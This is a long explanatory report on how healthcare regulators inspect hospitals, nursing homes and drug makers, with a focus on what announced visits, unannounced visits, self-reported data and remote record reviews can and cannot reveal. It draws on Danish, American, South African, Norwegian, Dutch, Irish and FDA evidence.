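The hospitals had little reason to prepare, because IKAS had agreed to keep the results private and not to let them affect accreditation. Managers in the announced group may therefore have done nothing, in which case the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours of hospitals deliberately not preparing, but could not confirm that any region had adopted this strategy. Even ordinary Danish surveys had no formal financial or organisational consequences, although IKAS published each hospital's accreditation status.

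The unannounced surveys were also only a partial surprise, because the hospitals knew that a survey was coming and some may have started preparing more than three months ahead. Hospitals that didn't know they would be surveyed might have done worse.

Preparation may also have little effect on many of these standards, because habits such as checking each patient's identity take longer to change than the afternoon needed to tidy a ward. Both groups also did so well that an extra week of effort could hardly have raised their scores. Ehlers and colleagues describe the Danish threshold for accreditation as relatively low and note that Denmark monitors its hospitals unusually closely. Unannounced visits might find more in a country with worse hospitals or tougher standards.

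Volunteering probably mattered less. Ten of the hospitals were due for a survey anyway and accepted the trial's survey instead. Seven of the other 20 declined, six of them in the Copenhagen region, most likely because their next full survey was due just after the trial. The surveyors are a bigger worry, because they knew which type of survey they were carrying out and had to use their judgement. Some expected a difference and others did not, but randomising the teams should have spread these expectations across both groups.

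The result does not strongly support announced surveys. Surveyors reported no more practical problems when they arrived unannounced, and hospital staff reacted well. If both methods find the same problems, the one that needs less preparation is cheaper for hospitals, although the trial did not measure costs.

Other Danish data suggest that announced surveys did detect real, though small, differences in care between hospitals. *Compliance with accreditation and recommended hospital care* (Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and colleagues, 2017) compared 11 hospitals that had earned full accreditation after an announced survey with 20 that had earned only partial accreditation. National registries recorded whether 68,780 patients with conditions such as stroke and hip fracture had received the care that guidelines recommend. The odds that a patient received a given recommended treatment or test were 20%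 higher at the fully accredited hospitals, with a margin of error from 1% to 43%. If partially accredited hospitals gave 80% of recommended care, for example, fully accredited ones would have given about 83%.

### Deaths during survey weeks

Surveyors were on the wards in both arms of the Danish trial, so the trial could not show whether their presence changed how staff behaved. American data can help answer that question because hospitals cannot predict the dates of the Joint Commission's unannounced visits. Patients admitted during a survey should therefore resemble those admitted a few weeks earlier or later.

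Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, using records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared 244,787 admissions during survey weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The two groups of patients had similar characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures.

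Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions, with a margin of error from about 1 to 22. The researchers also shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. According to an American government agency's summary of the study by Barnett and colleagues, mortality returned to its earlier level after the surveyors left.

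The drop was larger at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports an estimate that these hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they kept up the same vigilance all year. Given the margin of error, the adjusted difference at these hospitals could be as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.74 percentage points, so the same calculation could give anywhere from about 300 to 7,000 deaths prevented.

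Nobody knows what the hospitals did differently. The researchers found no significant change in *C. difficile* infections (a gut infection that spreads in hospitals), deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital, or two standard measures of patient safety. These measures are closer to what surveyors look at than overall mortality is. Barnett and his co-authors suspect that staff pay more attention when someone is watching, which is plausible, but the study did not test it. The result is worth checking elsewhere because it is unexplained and the margin of error around the effect nearly includes zero.

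If the effect is real, these hospitals could do slightly better in ordinary weeks with the staff and equipment they already have. The Joint Commission urged hospitals to work out what they do differently in survey weeks and do it all year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*.

An unannounced visit doesn't show surveyors a completely ordinary week. Surprise stops a hospital from preparing, but staff can still change what they do once the surveyors are in the building. American nursing homes also adjust their staffing around inspections. The change in mortality was too small to make a dangerous hospital look safe, but behaviour that staff can easily control, such as hand-washing, may change much more. Surveyors can partly correct for this by reading patient records that staff wrote in the weeks before the inspection began.

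### The South African trial

Neither of these studies shows whether accreditation improves hospitals in the long run. The best-known test of this is a randomised trial by Salmon and colleagues in 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Ten entered COHSASA's accreditation programme and ten served as controls. Results two years later covered 18 hospitals, nine in each group.

| Share of COHSASA's standards met | Accreditation hospitals | Control hospitals |
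|---|---|---|
| Overall, before and after | 48% → 78% | 43% → 43% |
| Critical criteria, before and after | 38% → 76% | 37% → 38% |

On compliance alone, the programme was a great success, although only one of the nine hospitals met enough of the standards to gain accreditation. The quality of care changed much less. The trial also tracked eight indicators of quality, and the median improvement on these was 2.4%. In *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*, Brubakk, Vist and colleagues (2015) list them. Nurses' own perception of the quality of care improved significantly. There was no significant change in:

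- patients' satisfaction
- how well patients understood their medicines
- whether medical records were accessible, or complete
- the completeness of notes on operations
- the labelling of ward stock
- hospital sanitation

With eight indicators, one significant result is weak evidence. If accreditation had no effect and the indicators were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result.

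The trial cannot show that accreditation failed to help patients, because it measured little of what happened to them. The researchers started with 12 indicators, including surgical wound infections and deaths of newborns, but dropped four because the data were too hard to collect. The hospitals and COHSASA had chosen the indicators. The follow-up was shorter than planned because the control hospitals wanted to join the programme. Brubakk and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

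COHSASA's programme taught hospitals to meet its own standards, and their scores rose by 30 points. But even the completeness of medical records, which seems easy to improve with better procedures, showed no clear change. A regulator that saw only the scores would have thought that care had improved greatly.

### What the reviews concluded

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, looked for controlled studies of whether inspecting healthcare organisations against outside standards improves care. Its review, *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), found only two qualifying studies, the South African trial and a study of an English programme of hospital inspections aimed at MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

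The English study had no control group, so it compared infection rates before and after the inspections began. After three months, there were about 100 fewer cases a quarter than the earlier trend predicted, and after two years about 70 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Infections had been falling before the programme started, and the inspections did not speed up the decline. The health service was also trying other measures against MRSA at the time, which makes the effect of the inspections even harder to isolate.

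Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence from both studies as "very low", which on their scale means that the true effect is very likely to differ substantially from the one the studies found. They could not say whether inspection improves compliance with standards, let alone patients' health. The rating reflects how little research exists, and inspections may still work well. The review covered studies up to June 2015, before the Danish trial and the survey-week study appeared.

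Later reviews cover more studies, though few are controlled trials. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021) included 76 studies from 22 countries, only one of them a randomised trial. They found fairly consistent links between accreditation and better safety culture, better scores on measures of how staff deliver care, and shorter hospital stays. Results on deaths and infections conflicted. Accreditation had no clear link with patient satisfaction or 30-day readmissions, and several studies reported more stress among staff.

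The review is more favourable than Cochrane's mainly because it included studies with weaker designs. Better-run hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation, so the differences found in a simple comparison may have existed before accreditation. At least one of the reviewers also worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation body.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and Feyman, 2018) found no difference in surgical deaths or readmissions between accredited and unaccredited hospitals. But state agencies inspect unaccredited hospitals, so the study compared private accreditation with state inspection and cannot show what would happen without either.

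The King's Fund review of December 2025 was also cautious. Ten years after Cochrane's search, there is still no firm answer on whether inspections improve care.

### Between the notice and the visit

Interviews in Norway help explain how an organisation can satisfy inspectors without changing its care. Norwegian inspectors announce most planned inspections about eight weeks ahead, in a letter that asks for documents such as guidelines and descriptions of who is responsible for what. For *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care* (2020), Hovlid, Teig and colleagues interviewed 75 inspectors, leaders and clinical staff before six such inspections of hospital and municipal services.

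Leaders in every organisation responded to the letter by assessing the service the inspectors were coming to see. Some leaders involved nurses, doctors and other clinical staff. Where these assessments found problems, leaders and staff began fixing them before the inspectors arrived. One organisation had already been working on the issue for two or three years and saw no need for new measures.

Other leaders assessed the service mainly by reading their own guidelines. One said that, after hearing about the inspection, "we find all the documents we have". These leaders concluded that care was adequate and changed little besides the guidelines. Their clinical staff disagreed, and one staff member said that staff had told management about the poor care several times. Some hoped the inspectors would expose the problems.

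The inspectors' attitude also seemed to matter. Two teams saw their job mainly as control and didn't expect improvements before the visit; one inspector said last-minute measures rarely last. Three teams told organisations to review their own practice in advance, and those organisations tended to do more before the visit. Six inspections are too few to show that the inspectors caused this, and the inspections covered different topics, from nutrition in nursing homes to suicide risk in psychiatric care. The researchers had no data on performance, so they could not tell whether the early improvements reached patients.

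Advance notice can therefore prompt useful work, but a trial that counts only failures found during the visit would miss it. In the Danish trial, real improvements made before an announced survey would have looked the same as temporary changes made for the visit. Telling them apart would require another check a few months later.

Norwegian inspectors don't always check whether an organisation's fixes change how staff work. *A retrospective review of how nonconformities are expressed and finalized* (Hovlid, Høifødt and colleagues, 2015) examined the correspondence from 36 inspections that had found breaches. In some cases, inspectors closed the case only after the organisation had documented changes in working practices. In at least 14, they accepted documented changes to structure alone, such as a revised guideline or a new division of responsibilities. None of the breaches that inspectors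 formally recorded concerned patient outcomes.

After a serious incident, such as an unexpected death, Norwegian inspectors rely even more on what the hospital reports. For *External inspection approaches and involvement of stakeholders' views in inspection* (2024), Øyri, Wiig and colleagues interviewed ten inspectors and officials and read the official guidance. Inspectors often had the hospital fill in a self-assessment template, and they seldom visited.

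According to the national guidance, this is because hospitals are responsible for their own safety work, so inspectors check whether a hospital has followed up the incident as the regulations require. The law calls for a prompt visit only when inspectors need one to understand the case. Workload probably plays a part too. In 2021, Norway's regional inspectorates registered 4,473 cases, or about 400 for each of the 11 offices. They found at least one breach of the law in 856 of the 2,241 cases they assessed, or 38%.

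A self-assessment can reveal a lot if the people who treated the patient help write it, since they know what happened and often why. If managers write it from the guidelines, they can make the same mistake as the leaders in Hovlid's interviews, who believed care was good because the documents were in order. An inspector who reads only the completed template may not be able to tell how it was written. Calling the ward or requesting the patient's original record could help.

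## Nursing homes: self-reported data, payroll records and visits

When an American nursing home sends an injured resident to hospital, it is supposed to report the injury in an assessment of the resident, and the hospital lists the injury on a bill to Medicare. Researchers can compare the two records to find out how often nursing homes leave serious falls out of the data that the government uses to rate them.

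### The five-star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, gives each nursing home an overall rating from one to five stars and publishes it on a website called Care Compare. The rating combines three parts:

- the results of inspections, which state agencies carry out about once a year
- staffing
- 15 quality measures, such as the share of residents who had a fall with a major injury

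Nursing homes once reported their own staffing, and they still supply most of the data behind the quality measures. CMS has partly acknowledged the problem with self-reporting. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) notes that CMS has added five measures based on insurance claims since 2016 and gives the quality measures less weight in the overall rating. But the quality measures are the only part of the rating meant to capture directly what happened to residents. Self-reported data also affects inspections, because state inspectors use the self-reported measures to help guide their visits.

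In 2018, CMS switched from nursing homes' own staffing reports to payroll data. A home could exaggerate its staffing on a form by writing down a higher number. Payroll entries link hours to particular people and dates, so an auditor can compare them with payslips, bank payments and tax records. The home still runs its own payroll, so the source is not perfectly independent, but a false figure takes more work, because the home must also fake wages, and it leaves more evidence.

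Dated records also allow comparisons between weekends and weekdays, or between the week of an inspection and an ordinary one. Homes adjust their staffing around inspections, so an inspector may count more nurses on duty than residents usually see. But payroll records cannot show what staff did during a shift or how well they did it.

### Serious falls that homes did not report

CMS still gets its figures on falls from the homes. Staff assess each resident on arrival, every 90 days, after any significant change in health and at the end of the stay, using a standard form called the Minimum Data Set. They record how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last assessment. Major injuries are broken bones, dislocated joints and certain head injuries. When a resident goes into hospital, the home must complete a discharge assessment within 14 days. CMS expects the home to correct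 the form if it later learns that a fall was more serious than it had thought.

A nursing home that doesn't report a resident's fall improves its published fall rate and perhaps its star rating. The hospital that treats the resident gains nothing by leaving out the fall, and it has to put a diagnosis on its bill.

In a 2019 study, Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues at the University of Chicago matched hospital bills to nursing homes' assessments. They found 150,828 falls that caused major injuries among residents between 2011 and 2015, of which homes had reported only 57.5%, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Sanghavi and Chen later extended the data to 2017 for long-stay residents, who live in the home rather than stay there to recover from an illness or operation.

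The US health department's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, then made its own comparison with newer data. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) covers July 2022 to June 2023. Investigators searched hospital claims for diagnosis codes indicating both a fall and a major injury. They matched each patient to a nursing home's discharge assessment dated within a day of the hospital admission, then checked whether the home had recorded at least one fall with major injury. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 such falls.

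| Period | Serious falls found in hospital claims | Unreported, all residents | Unreported, long-stay residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2015 | 150,828 | 42.5% | 37% |
| 2011 to 2017 | 98,669 (long-stay only) | not studied | 40% |
| July 2022 to June 2023 | 42,236 | 43.5% | 27% |

The share of falls among all residents that homes reported hardly changed in a decade. Homes may have become better at reporting falls among long-stay residents, but the studies defined a long stay differently, and the Inspector General included people in privately run Medicare plans, whom the Chicago researchers left out. The falls measure that counts towards a home's star rating covers only long-stay residents, and for that measure the headline figure of 43% overstates the problem.

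The Inspector General did not investigate why homes failed to report falls. Some may have learned how badly a resident was hurt only after a hospital X-ray, and never updated the form. A home that recorded the fall but described the injury as minor would also count as not reporting it. But ignorance can't explain all the missing reports. Sanghavi and Chen included only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, when staff could easily have learned about a broken hip, and 40% of the falls were still unreported.

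Hospital claims contain errors too. If a hospital leaves out the code for a fall, the comparison misses it. The matching rule could also count a fall that a short-stay resident had at home on the day of discharge, which might explain a little of the 54% non-reporting rate among short-stay residents. Neither problem seems large enough to account for 18,369 missing falls.

### How missing falls affect the ratings

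Published fall rates are too low, and families can't rely on them to compare homes because some homes leave out a much larger share of their falls than others. Homes with the lowest published rates, up to 2% of long-stay residents, had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that HHS OIG found in hospital claims. Homes with published rates of 5% or more had left out about one-third. One large New York home with five stars had reported 3 of its 13 serious falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

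The Inspector General concluded that low published rates are likely due to missing reports rather than fewer falls. The pattern alone doesn't prove this, since leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate whatever its real rate is. Sanghavi and Chen provide better evidence. They grouped homes by the share of falls each had reported, then compared each group's published fall rate with how often its residents went to hospital after a serious fall.

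| Share of serious falls the home reported | Published fall rate | Hospital admissions for serious falls per 100 residents | Average stars for quality measures | Average stars for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2.63% | 1.2 | 3.69 | 2.69 |
| 50% to 80% | 3.51% | 1.5 | 3.51 | 2.74 |
| Above 80% | 3.71% | 1.3 | 3.52 | 2.84 |

Homes that reported the smallest share of their falls looked about 29% safer in the published rates than homes that reported the largest share. In the hospital data, the difference was only about 8%. Families who used the website to avoid falls would therefore often have been directed to homes that underreported them. The homes with the worst reporting also had slightly better ratings for quality measures and slightly worse ratings from inspectors.

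Those differences in stars are small, and in the later data a home's overall rating was almost unrelated to how accurately it reported falls. Five-star homes left out 45% of serious falls, compared with 43% for one-star homes.

Poor reporting was widespread. About 70% of the homes that Sanghavi and Chen studied had reported fewer than 80% of their serious falls. Homes had also reported only 67.7% of the 39,894 severe pressure ulcers (wounds from lying or sitting in one position for too long) that put residents in hospital. States where homes reported more falls tended to report fewer ulcers, whereas homes that simply hid bad news would be expected to report both poorly. Homes with more white residents were better at reporting falls, and homes with more Black residents were better at reporting ulcers. The researchers could not explain this.

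For-profit homes did not report 45% of their falls in the Inspector General's data, compared with 39% for nonprofit homes and 33% for government homes. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. The Inspector General suggests that some states may train or inspect homes better. But rural homes did not report 31% of falls, compared with 48% for other homes. The three states with the best reporting (South Dakota, Vermont and North Dakota) are very rural, so their better reporting may not be due to their regulators.

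### What CMS has changed

HHS OIG recommended that CMS make the falls data accurate and consider similar fixes for other measures. CMS agreed with both recommendations, but in September 2026 HHS OIG still listed them as unimplemented, with the next update due in January 2027.

CMS has set up a programme to audit selected homes' medical records against their assessments. It begins with the measures that affect Medicare payments and covers data submitted from October 2024. Such audits can catch a fall that a home recorded in its nursing notes but left off the assessment, but not a fall that nobody wrote down. According to Sanghavi and Chen, earlier government reviews had a similar weakness, because they relied heavily on the assessments as a starting point and so missed events that homes had not reported at all.

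Adding hospital claims to the falls measure would help more. CMS convened a panel of experts, who split evenly between two versions. The narrower version would use claims only to correct the severity of falls that homes had already reported. If a home reported a fall without injury and the hospital found a broken hip, the fall would count as serious, but a fall the home never reported would still not count. The broader version would also count falls that appear only in the claims, much as the Inspector General did. CMS intends to revise the measure, but the Inspector General warned that this could take years.

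CMS plans to include the long-stay falls measure in a programme that adjusts homes' Medicare payments, which will give homes a stronger reason not to report falls. The problem also extends beyond nursing homes. In a presentation about the study, HHS OIG (2026) cited an earlier finding that agencies caring for people in their own homes had not accurately reported 55% of serious falls.

Even the broader version would cover only falls that led to hospital treatment. Claims don't show when a resident waited an hour for help to reach the toilet, so CMS would still need homes' own reports, visits or residents' accounts to learn about most daily care.

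### Why more reported incidents can be good news

A rise in reported incidents may mean that care has become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to report. The Dutch health inspectorate faced this problem after visiting 93 homes for older people in 2009 and 2010 to check how safely they handled medicines. Inspectors found serious risks, such as poor storage and untrained staff, and told the homes to fix them. When inspectors returned in 2011, almost all the homes had reduced the risks. Yet over roughly the same period, homes reported a sharp increase in the share of residents affected by a medication error.

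Vermeulen, Kleefstra and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the impact of supervision on reducing medication risks*, looked for an explanation at ten of the homes, including some where reported incidents had risen most and some where they had fallen most. Inspectors had found risks in 52 of the 115 areas they assessed at these homes in 2010 (45%), and in 20 a year later (17%).

Staff at the homes said that their colleagues had become less afraid of punishment, knew better what to report and had begun to report small mistakes. One manager recalled that there used to be very few reports because employees did not report errors. Some homes had also made real improvements, such as double-checking medicines and having staff wear "do not disturb" jackets while handing them out.

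Suppose a nursing home has 100 medication errors a month and staff report 20% of them, so there are 20 reports. After a regulator's visits, errors fall to 80 a month but staff report 50% of them, so reports double to 40. If the regulator saw only the reports, it would conclude that its visits had made care more dangerous.

This account of what happened in the Netherlands is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The researchers had no independent count of medication errors comparable to the hospital claims in the American studies, so nobody knows whether errors fell. Three of the four authors worked for the inspectorate, and one of them conducted the interviews by telephone in late 2013. Interviewees may have been reluctant to tell their regulator that its visits had achieved nothing, although some did say that most improvements were their own idea. Inspectors also measured the fall in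 risks themselves, by scoring the topics they had told homes to improve.

Even if the study's explanation is only partly right, a regulator that punishes homes for high numbers of incidents encourages them to report fewer. To get honest reports, the regulator has to judge a home partly by how it responds to incidents, and it needs another source for the actual number.

### Poor care in inspected Irish homes

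Irish inspectors faced a different problem, because visits can miss poor care. In June 2025 the broadcaster RTÉ showed undercover footage from two nursing homes run by Emeis Ireland, The Residence Portlaoise and Firstcare Beneavin Manor in Dublin. A reporter's colleague had taken a job as a carer in each. According to RTÉ (2025), the company apologised for poor care, improper moving and handling of residents, and breaches of their dignity and rights.

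The regulator, the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), told a parliamentary committee that it had inspected Beneavin Manor four times and Portlaoise three times over 18 months (HIQA, 2025). Its reports on both homes had raised concerns about staffing, supervision and management.

Inspectors had already found many of the problems at Portlaoise. Aoife Hegarty, who reported the programme, wrote afterwards that a February 2025 inspection had assessed the home on eight categories of regulation and found it non-compliant on six and fully compliant on none. Inspectors had noted a staff shortage. Yet the number of residents had grown from 55 to 70 since the previous inspection, and a ban on new admissions took effect only on 22 April. RTÉ says the home then breached the ban. Better evidence would have made little difference here, because HIQA already knew the home was failing and was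 slow to stop it from growing.

Beneavin Manor is harder to interpret. In November 2024, inspectors checked it against 16 categories of regulation, found it compliant on most and failed it on none. They described it as well managed and its residents as very happy. A few months later, the undercover carer found staff struggling with shortages and time pressure. The home may have declined after the inspection, or the inspectors may have missed existing problems.

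HIQA told the committee that the two homes had different problems. One had immature management systems, which inspectors could clearly see. In the other, staff knew what they should do but were not doing it, and HIQA said this kind of poor culture "may not be readily visible on inspection". For example, a carer may describe how to lift a resident safely, and do it correctly while an inspector watches, but not do so at other times. Unannounced hospital surveys have the same limitation, whereas an undercover carer can watch colleagues who don't know that anyone is checking.

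HIQA also had reports from the homes themselves. Beneavin Manor had sent it almost 200 notifications of alleged, suspected or confirmed abuse, according to the Irish Examiner's *Almost 200 allegations of abuse at nursing home*. These ranged from a disrespectful tone of voice or an argument between residents to much more serious allegations. RTÉ reported that Portlaoise had sent 40 between December 2023 and June 2025. HIQA cautioned that a high number of notifications can indicate a strong culture of recognising and reporting incidents, much as the Dutch researchers had argued. That may be true in general, but at Beneavin Manor it would have been wrong, or at best incomplete, to treat the number as reassuring.

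Two homes chosen by a television programme cannot show how common poor care is in Ireland. In a 2022 survey of 718 residents at 53 homes, 90% described their experience as good or very good. But residents who depend on staff for food and washing may hesitate to criticise them, and a national average does not show what care is like on a particular ward.

### The review of Irish inspections

After the broadcast, the Irish government had the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars review how HIQA inspects nursing homes. The firm's *Review of Regulatory Inspection Process* (2026) concludes that the process is fundamentally "effective", meaning that inspectors carry out their legal duties consistently within the existing rules.

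HIQA carried out 757 inspections in 2025, 715 of them unannounced. It visited each of Ireland's roughly 550 nursing homes at least once, and over 30% of them more than once. Inspectors must spend 90% of their on-site time in the areas where residents live and receive care, which limits how long they can spend reading policies in an office.

But the reviewers based their verdict mainly on the inspection process. They read procedures, watched demonstrations, checked a sample of inspections against HIQA's records, and met groups that represent homes and residents. They did not return to inspected homes to see whether inspectors had missed poor care. Their work can show that HIQA follows its method, but not how often that method gives a failing home a good report, which is what families wanted to know after the broadcast.

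The review's details are less reassuring than its conclusion. Inspectors typically check fewer than half of the 34 regulations on a visit, choosing them by risk. Homes have become larger, and one day is often too short to cover all areas of a home. The regulations don't explicitly set requirements for culture and behaviour, and the reviewers accept that these may be hard to judge in a single visit.

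Inspectors can also miss poor care by chance. Suppose staff on one corridor are rough with residents on one day in ten. A one-day inspection has a 10% chance of falling on such a day, and two inspections have a 19% chance of catching at least one. Even then, the inspector will see the rough treatment only if they are in that corridor and the staff behave as they would if nobody were watching.

Staffing is also hard to judge because Irish law leaves each home to decide how many staff it needs, so inspectors have no national standard to compare staffing levels with. The Department of Health is developing one. HIQA has gained the power to request monitoring information between inspections. If it used that power to collect dated payroll records, inspectors could check whether the staffing they saw on a visit was normal. A staffing standard would be much harder to enforce if inspectors could count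 staff only on the days they visited.

HIQA could also learn more from people who are in the home every day. It gives residents questionnaires only for announced inspections, which made up about 5% of visits in 2025, although residents and families can fill in an online survey at any time. It has no questionnaire for staff. Workers can report wrongdoing under whistleblower protection, and HIQA received 214 such reports about nursing homes in 2025, up from 177 the year before. Forvis Mazars recommends exploring more ways to learn about the experiences of residents and staff. A confidential survey of carers could gather some of the information that RTÉ got by going undercover.

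The review also recommends that the law require homes to assess their own culture and behaviour, with inspectors reviewing the results. This recommendation looks weaker. A well-run home might learn something from the exercise, but one where staff mistreat residents and managers don't notice or don't care would probably give itself a good report. Norwegian managers made a similar mistake when they judged their services by reading their own guidelines. The assessments would be more useful if HIQA compared them with staff surveys, complaints and findings from visits at unusual hours.

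After the broadcast, HIQA inspected the two homes in the early morning and late at night as well as during the day. It also reviewed the company's other homes. Restrictions applied to seven of 24 homes during the period covered by a later set of reports, in some cases stopping new admissions, and two homes were still under restrictions in mid-June 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Hiqa made garda referrals over Emeis nursing homes after abuse concerns*.

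The undercover material was harder to use. HIQA asked RTÉ for its footage and documents soon after the programme, and told parliament that the broadcaster had agreed to help. But HIQA's chief inspector has no power to compel outsiders to hand over evidence, and Forvis Mazars recommends addressing this gap. A year later, HIQA had still not published its reports on the two filmed homes, because it was waiting for the outcome of legal proceedings over access to evidence.

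## Medicines, clinical trials and Medicare: records requested before a visit

Medicines regulators often ask a company for records before they visit it, and sometimes they never visit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has too few investigators to rely on visits alone. In January 2024 it had 4,743 drug manufacturing sites to inspect, 58% of them abroad. In the year to September 2023 it carried out 1,065 inspections, enough to reach each site about once every four and a half years. These figures come from *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO also found that FDA had hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 drug investigators since October 2021 and lost the same number.

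### FDA's power to demand records

Since 2012, FDA has been able to demand that a drug manufacturer send it records that an investigator could otherwise inspect in person. The law lets FDA do this "in advance of or in lieu of" an inspection. In 2022 Congress extended the power to makers of medical devices and to sites involved in clinical research.

FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) explains how the agency uses this power. FDA must describe the records it wants and give its reason for wanting them. It may ask for a reply within 15 calendar days, or 30 if the records need translating, and sometimes sooner. A company that refuses may be breaking the law. FDA can ask for:

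- records of particular batches, including test results
- a summary of all the batches a factory made and what happened to each
- summaries of manufacturing problems and the company's investigations of them
- standard operating procedures
- read-only access to the company's databases

All of these except the operating procedures can provide evidence of performance. FDA can also combine requests to keep the company from choosing the evidence. For example, it could ask for the summary of all batches, pick several that the factory rejected or released late, and then demand the full records for those batches.

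FDA uses the term "remote regulatory assessment" for any examination of a company or its records that it conducts entirely at a distance. Companies must comply with demands for records under the 2012 law, but they can decline video tours, video calls and screen-sharing, or withdraw partway through, and FDA will not take enforcement action for that reason alone. A company waiting for approval of a new drug still has a strong reason to agree, because refusing may delay the decision.

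Legally, a remote assessment of a drug maker is not an inspection. If FDA investigators visit later, they confirm any problems from the remote assessment in person before adding them to the official list of inspection findings. FDA can still issue a warning letter or block imports based on records alone, and it generally inspects afterwards to check that the company has fixed the problem. It can also approve a drug without a visit when the records are good enough. FDA is therefore more likely to check a bad remote result in person than a good one, so it is less likely to discover problems the remote assessment missed.

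### What remote reviews have found

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA had used its power to request records sparingly, for example to oversee 10 establishments in places covered by travel warnings. It paused most inspections in March 2020 and conducted nearly 600 remote records reviews in fiscal year 2021 to gather information it would normally collect on a visit. These reviews became less common as inspections resumed.

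FDA also sent requests about specific dangers. After finding hand sanitiser contaminated with methanol, which can be toxic when absorbed through the skin, it sent about 700 requests to manufacturers to check whether they were doing the required tests. It sent about 170 more to makers of liquid medicines such as cough syrup, after contaminated products were linked to more than 300 deaths outside the United States, mainly of young children. Some manufacturers failed to reply or sent inadequate records, and FDA issued warning letters and import alerts, which allow officials to detain a company's products at the border.

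Remote review works well for checking whether a company tested its ingredients. A company that never did has no results to send, so it must admit this, stay silent or forge them. A general request for evidence of good quality control would be much easier to satisfy.

Searches found no official figure for how often remote reviews led to regulatory action or a visit. However, FDA officials told GAO they expected the number of inspections prompted by specific concerns to stay above pre-pandemic levels, partly because investigators had to follow up on import alerts that resulted from remote reviews.

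FDA may have missed serious problems while it stayed away. In fiscal year 2019 it carried out 1,671 drug inspections and put 13% of them, about 220, in its most serious category. In fiscal year 2021 it carried out only 365 and put 30%, about 110, in that category. The percentage rose because FDA concentrated on urgent cases, but the number of inspections with serious findings fell by about half. Remote reviews may have caught some of the missed problems, but nobody can say how many without the results of those reviews.

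GAO had warned early in the pandemic that the alternatives to inspection were "not a comprehensive or long-term substitute", according to RAPS's *GAO calls on FDA to plan for backlog*. It also recommended that FDA fully assess these tools, and FDA agreed, according to Crowell & Moring's *GAO Calls on FDA to Prepare to Resume Inspections of Drug Manufacturers*. One useful test would be to count the serious problems that investigators found only on site at factories that FDA reviewed remotely in 2021 and visited later. FDA also requested records from about 50 establishments to prepare for planned inspections, so it could make the same comparison there, with a much shorter gap between the records review and the visit.

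GAO's interviews in 2024 suggest that many early requests were too vague. All six industry groups said that companies struggled to understand what FDA wanted, and three said that companies might send a large volume of records in the hope that some would meet the request. Of ten investigators, three complained about the volume and three said that companies had sent the wrong documents. These groups were small, and GAO did not claim that their views were representative. FDA has since promised clearer descriptions in its requests.

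### What a remote review cannot show

Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, FDA conducted only nine remote evaluations of drug factories by video or other live link. The company controls the camera, so investigators see only what its staff choose to show them. FDA can take regulatory action if a company stops an investigator from photographing a machine during a visit, but not if an employee on a video call refuses to point the camera at it. Thick walls or interference from equipment also left some parts of factories without usable Wi-Fi.

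Records have a different weakness, which is that the company's own staff write them. After contaminated eye drops caused infections, vision loss and deaths, the FDA inspected the factory and found that staff had not followed procedures meant to prevent contamination. Inspectors could not have learned this from the written procedures alone, and could have learned it from batch records only if staff had recorded what they actually did.

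FDA can avoid relying on the company by using another regulator's inspection. In fiscal year 2023, it used almost 200 reports by European regulators on factories in their own countries instead of inspecting the factories itself. This works only if the other regulator has recently visited the factory and written a detailed report. A foreign regulator once sent FDA a three-page report with too little detail to use.

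FDA is also testing whether advance notice affects what investigators find. It has usually given foreign factories notice. In a pilot, it is now comparing inspections announced at least eight weeks ahead with inspections announced at most 72 hours ahead. By May 2024 it had begun 114 pilot inspections in India and 28 in China, 110 of them at short notice. It plans about 250 of each type. These factories can lose access to the American market if an inspection goes badly, so they have a much stronger reason to prepare than the hospitals in the Danish trial. FDA expects the final results to take several years.

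### One-day assessments

In April 2026 FDA began piloting one-day visits to lower-risk sites, including food producers, makers of medical products and clinical research sites. It selects sites by product type, past inspection results and how they operate (FDA, 2026). An AI tool helps identify low-risk sites (Foley & Lardner, *FDA’s One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot*, 2026). Higher-risk and more complex facilities are not eligible. FDA will still use longer inspections in many cases, especially for first visits before approval and visits prompted by a specific concern (King & Spalding, *FDA’s New Oversight Tool*, 2026).

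Investigators don't have to tell a company that they plan to stay for only one day. FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026) notes that the company may not find out until the visit ends. Investigators can extend the visit if they find something significant, and Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, said any safety issue could be a reason to extend it.

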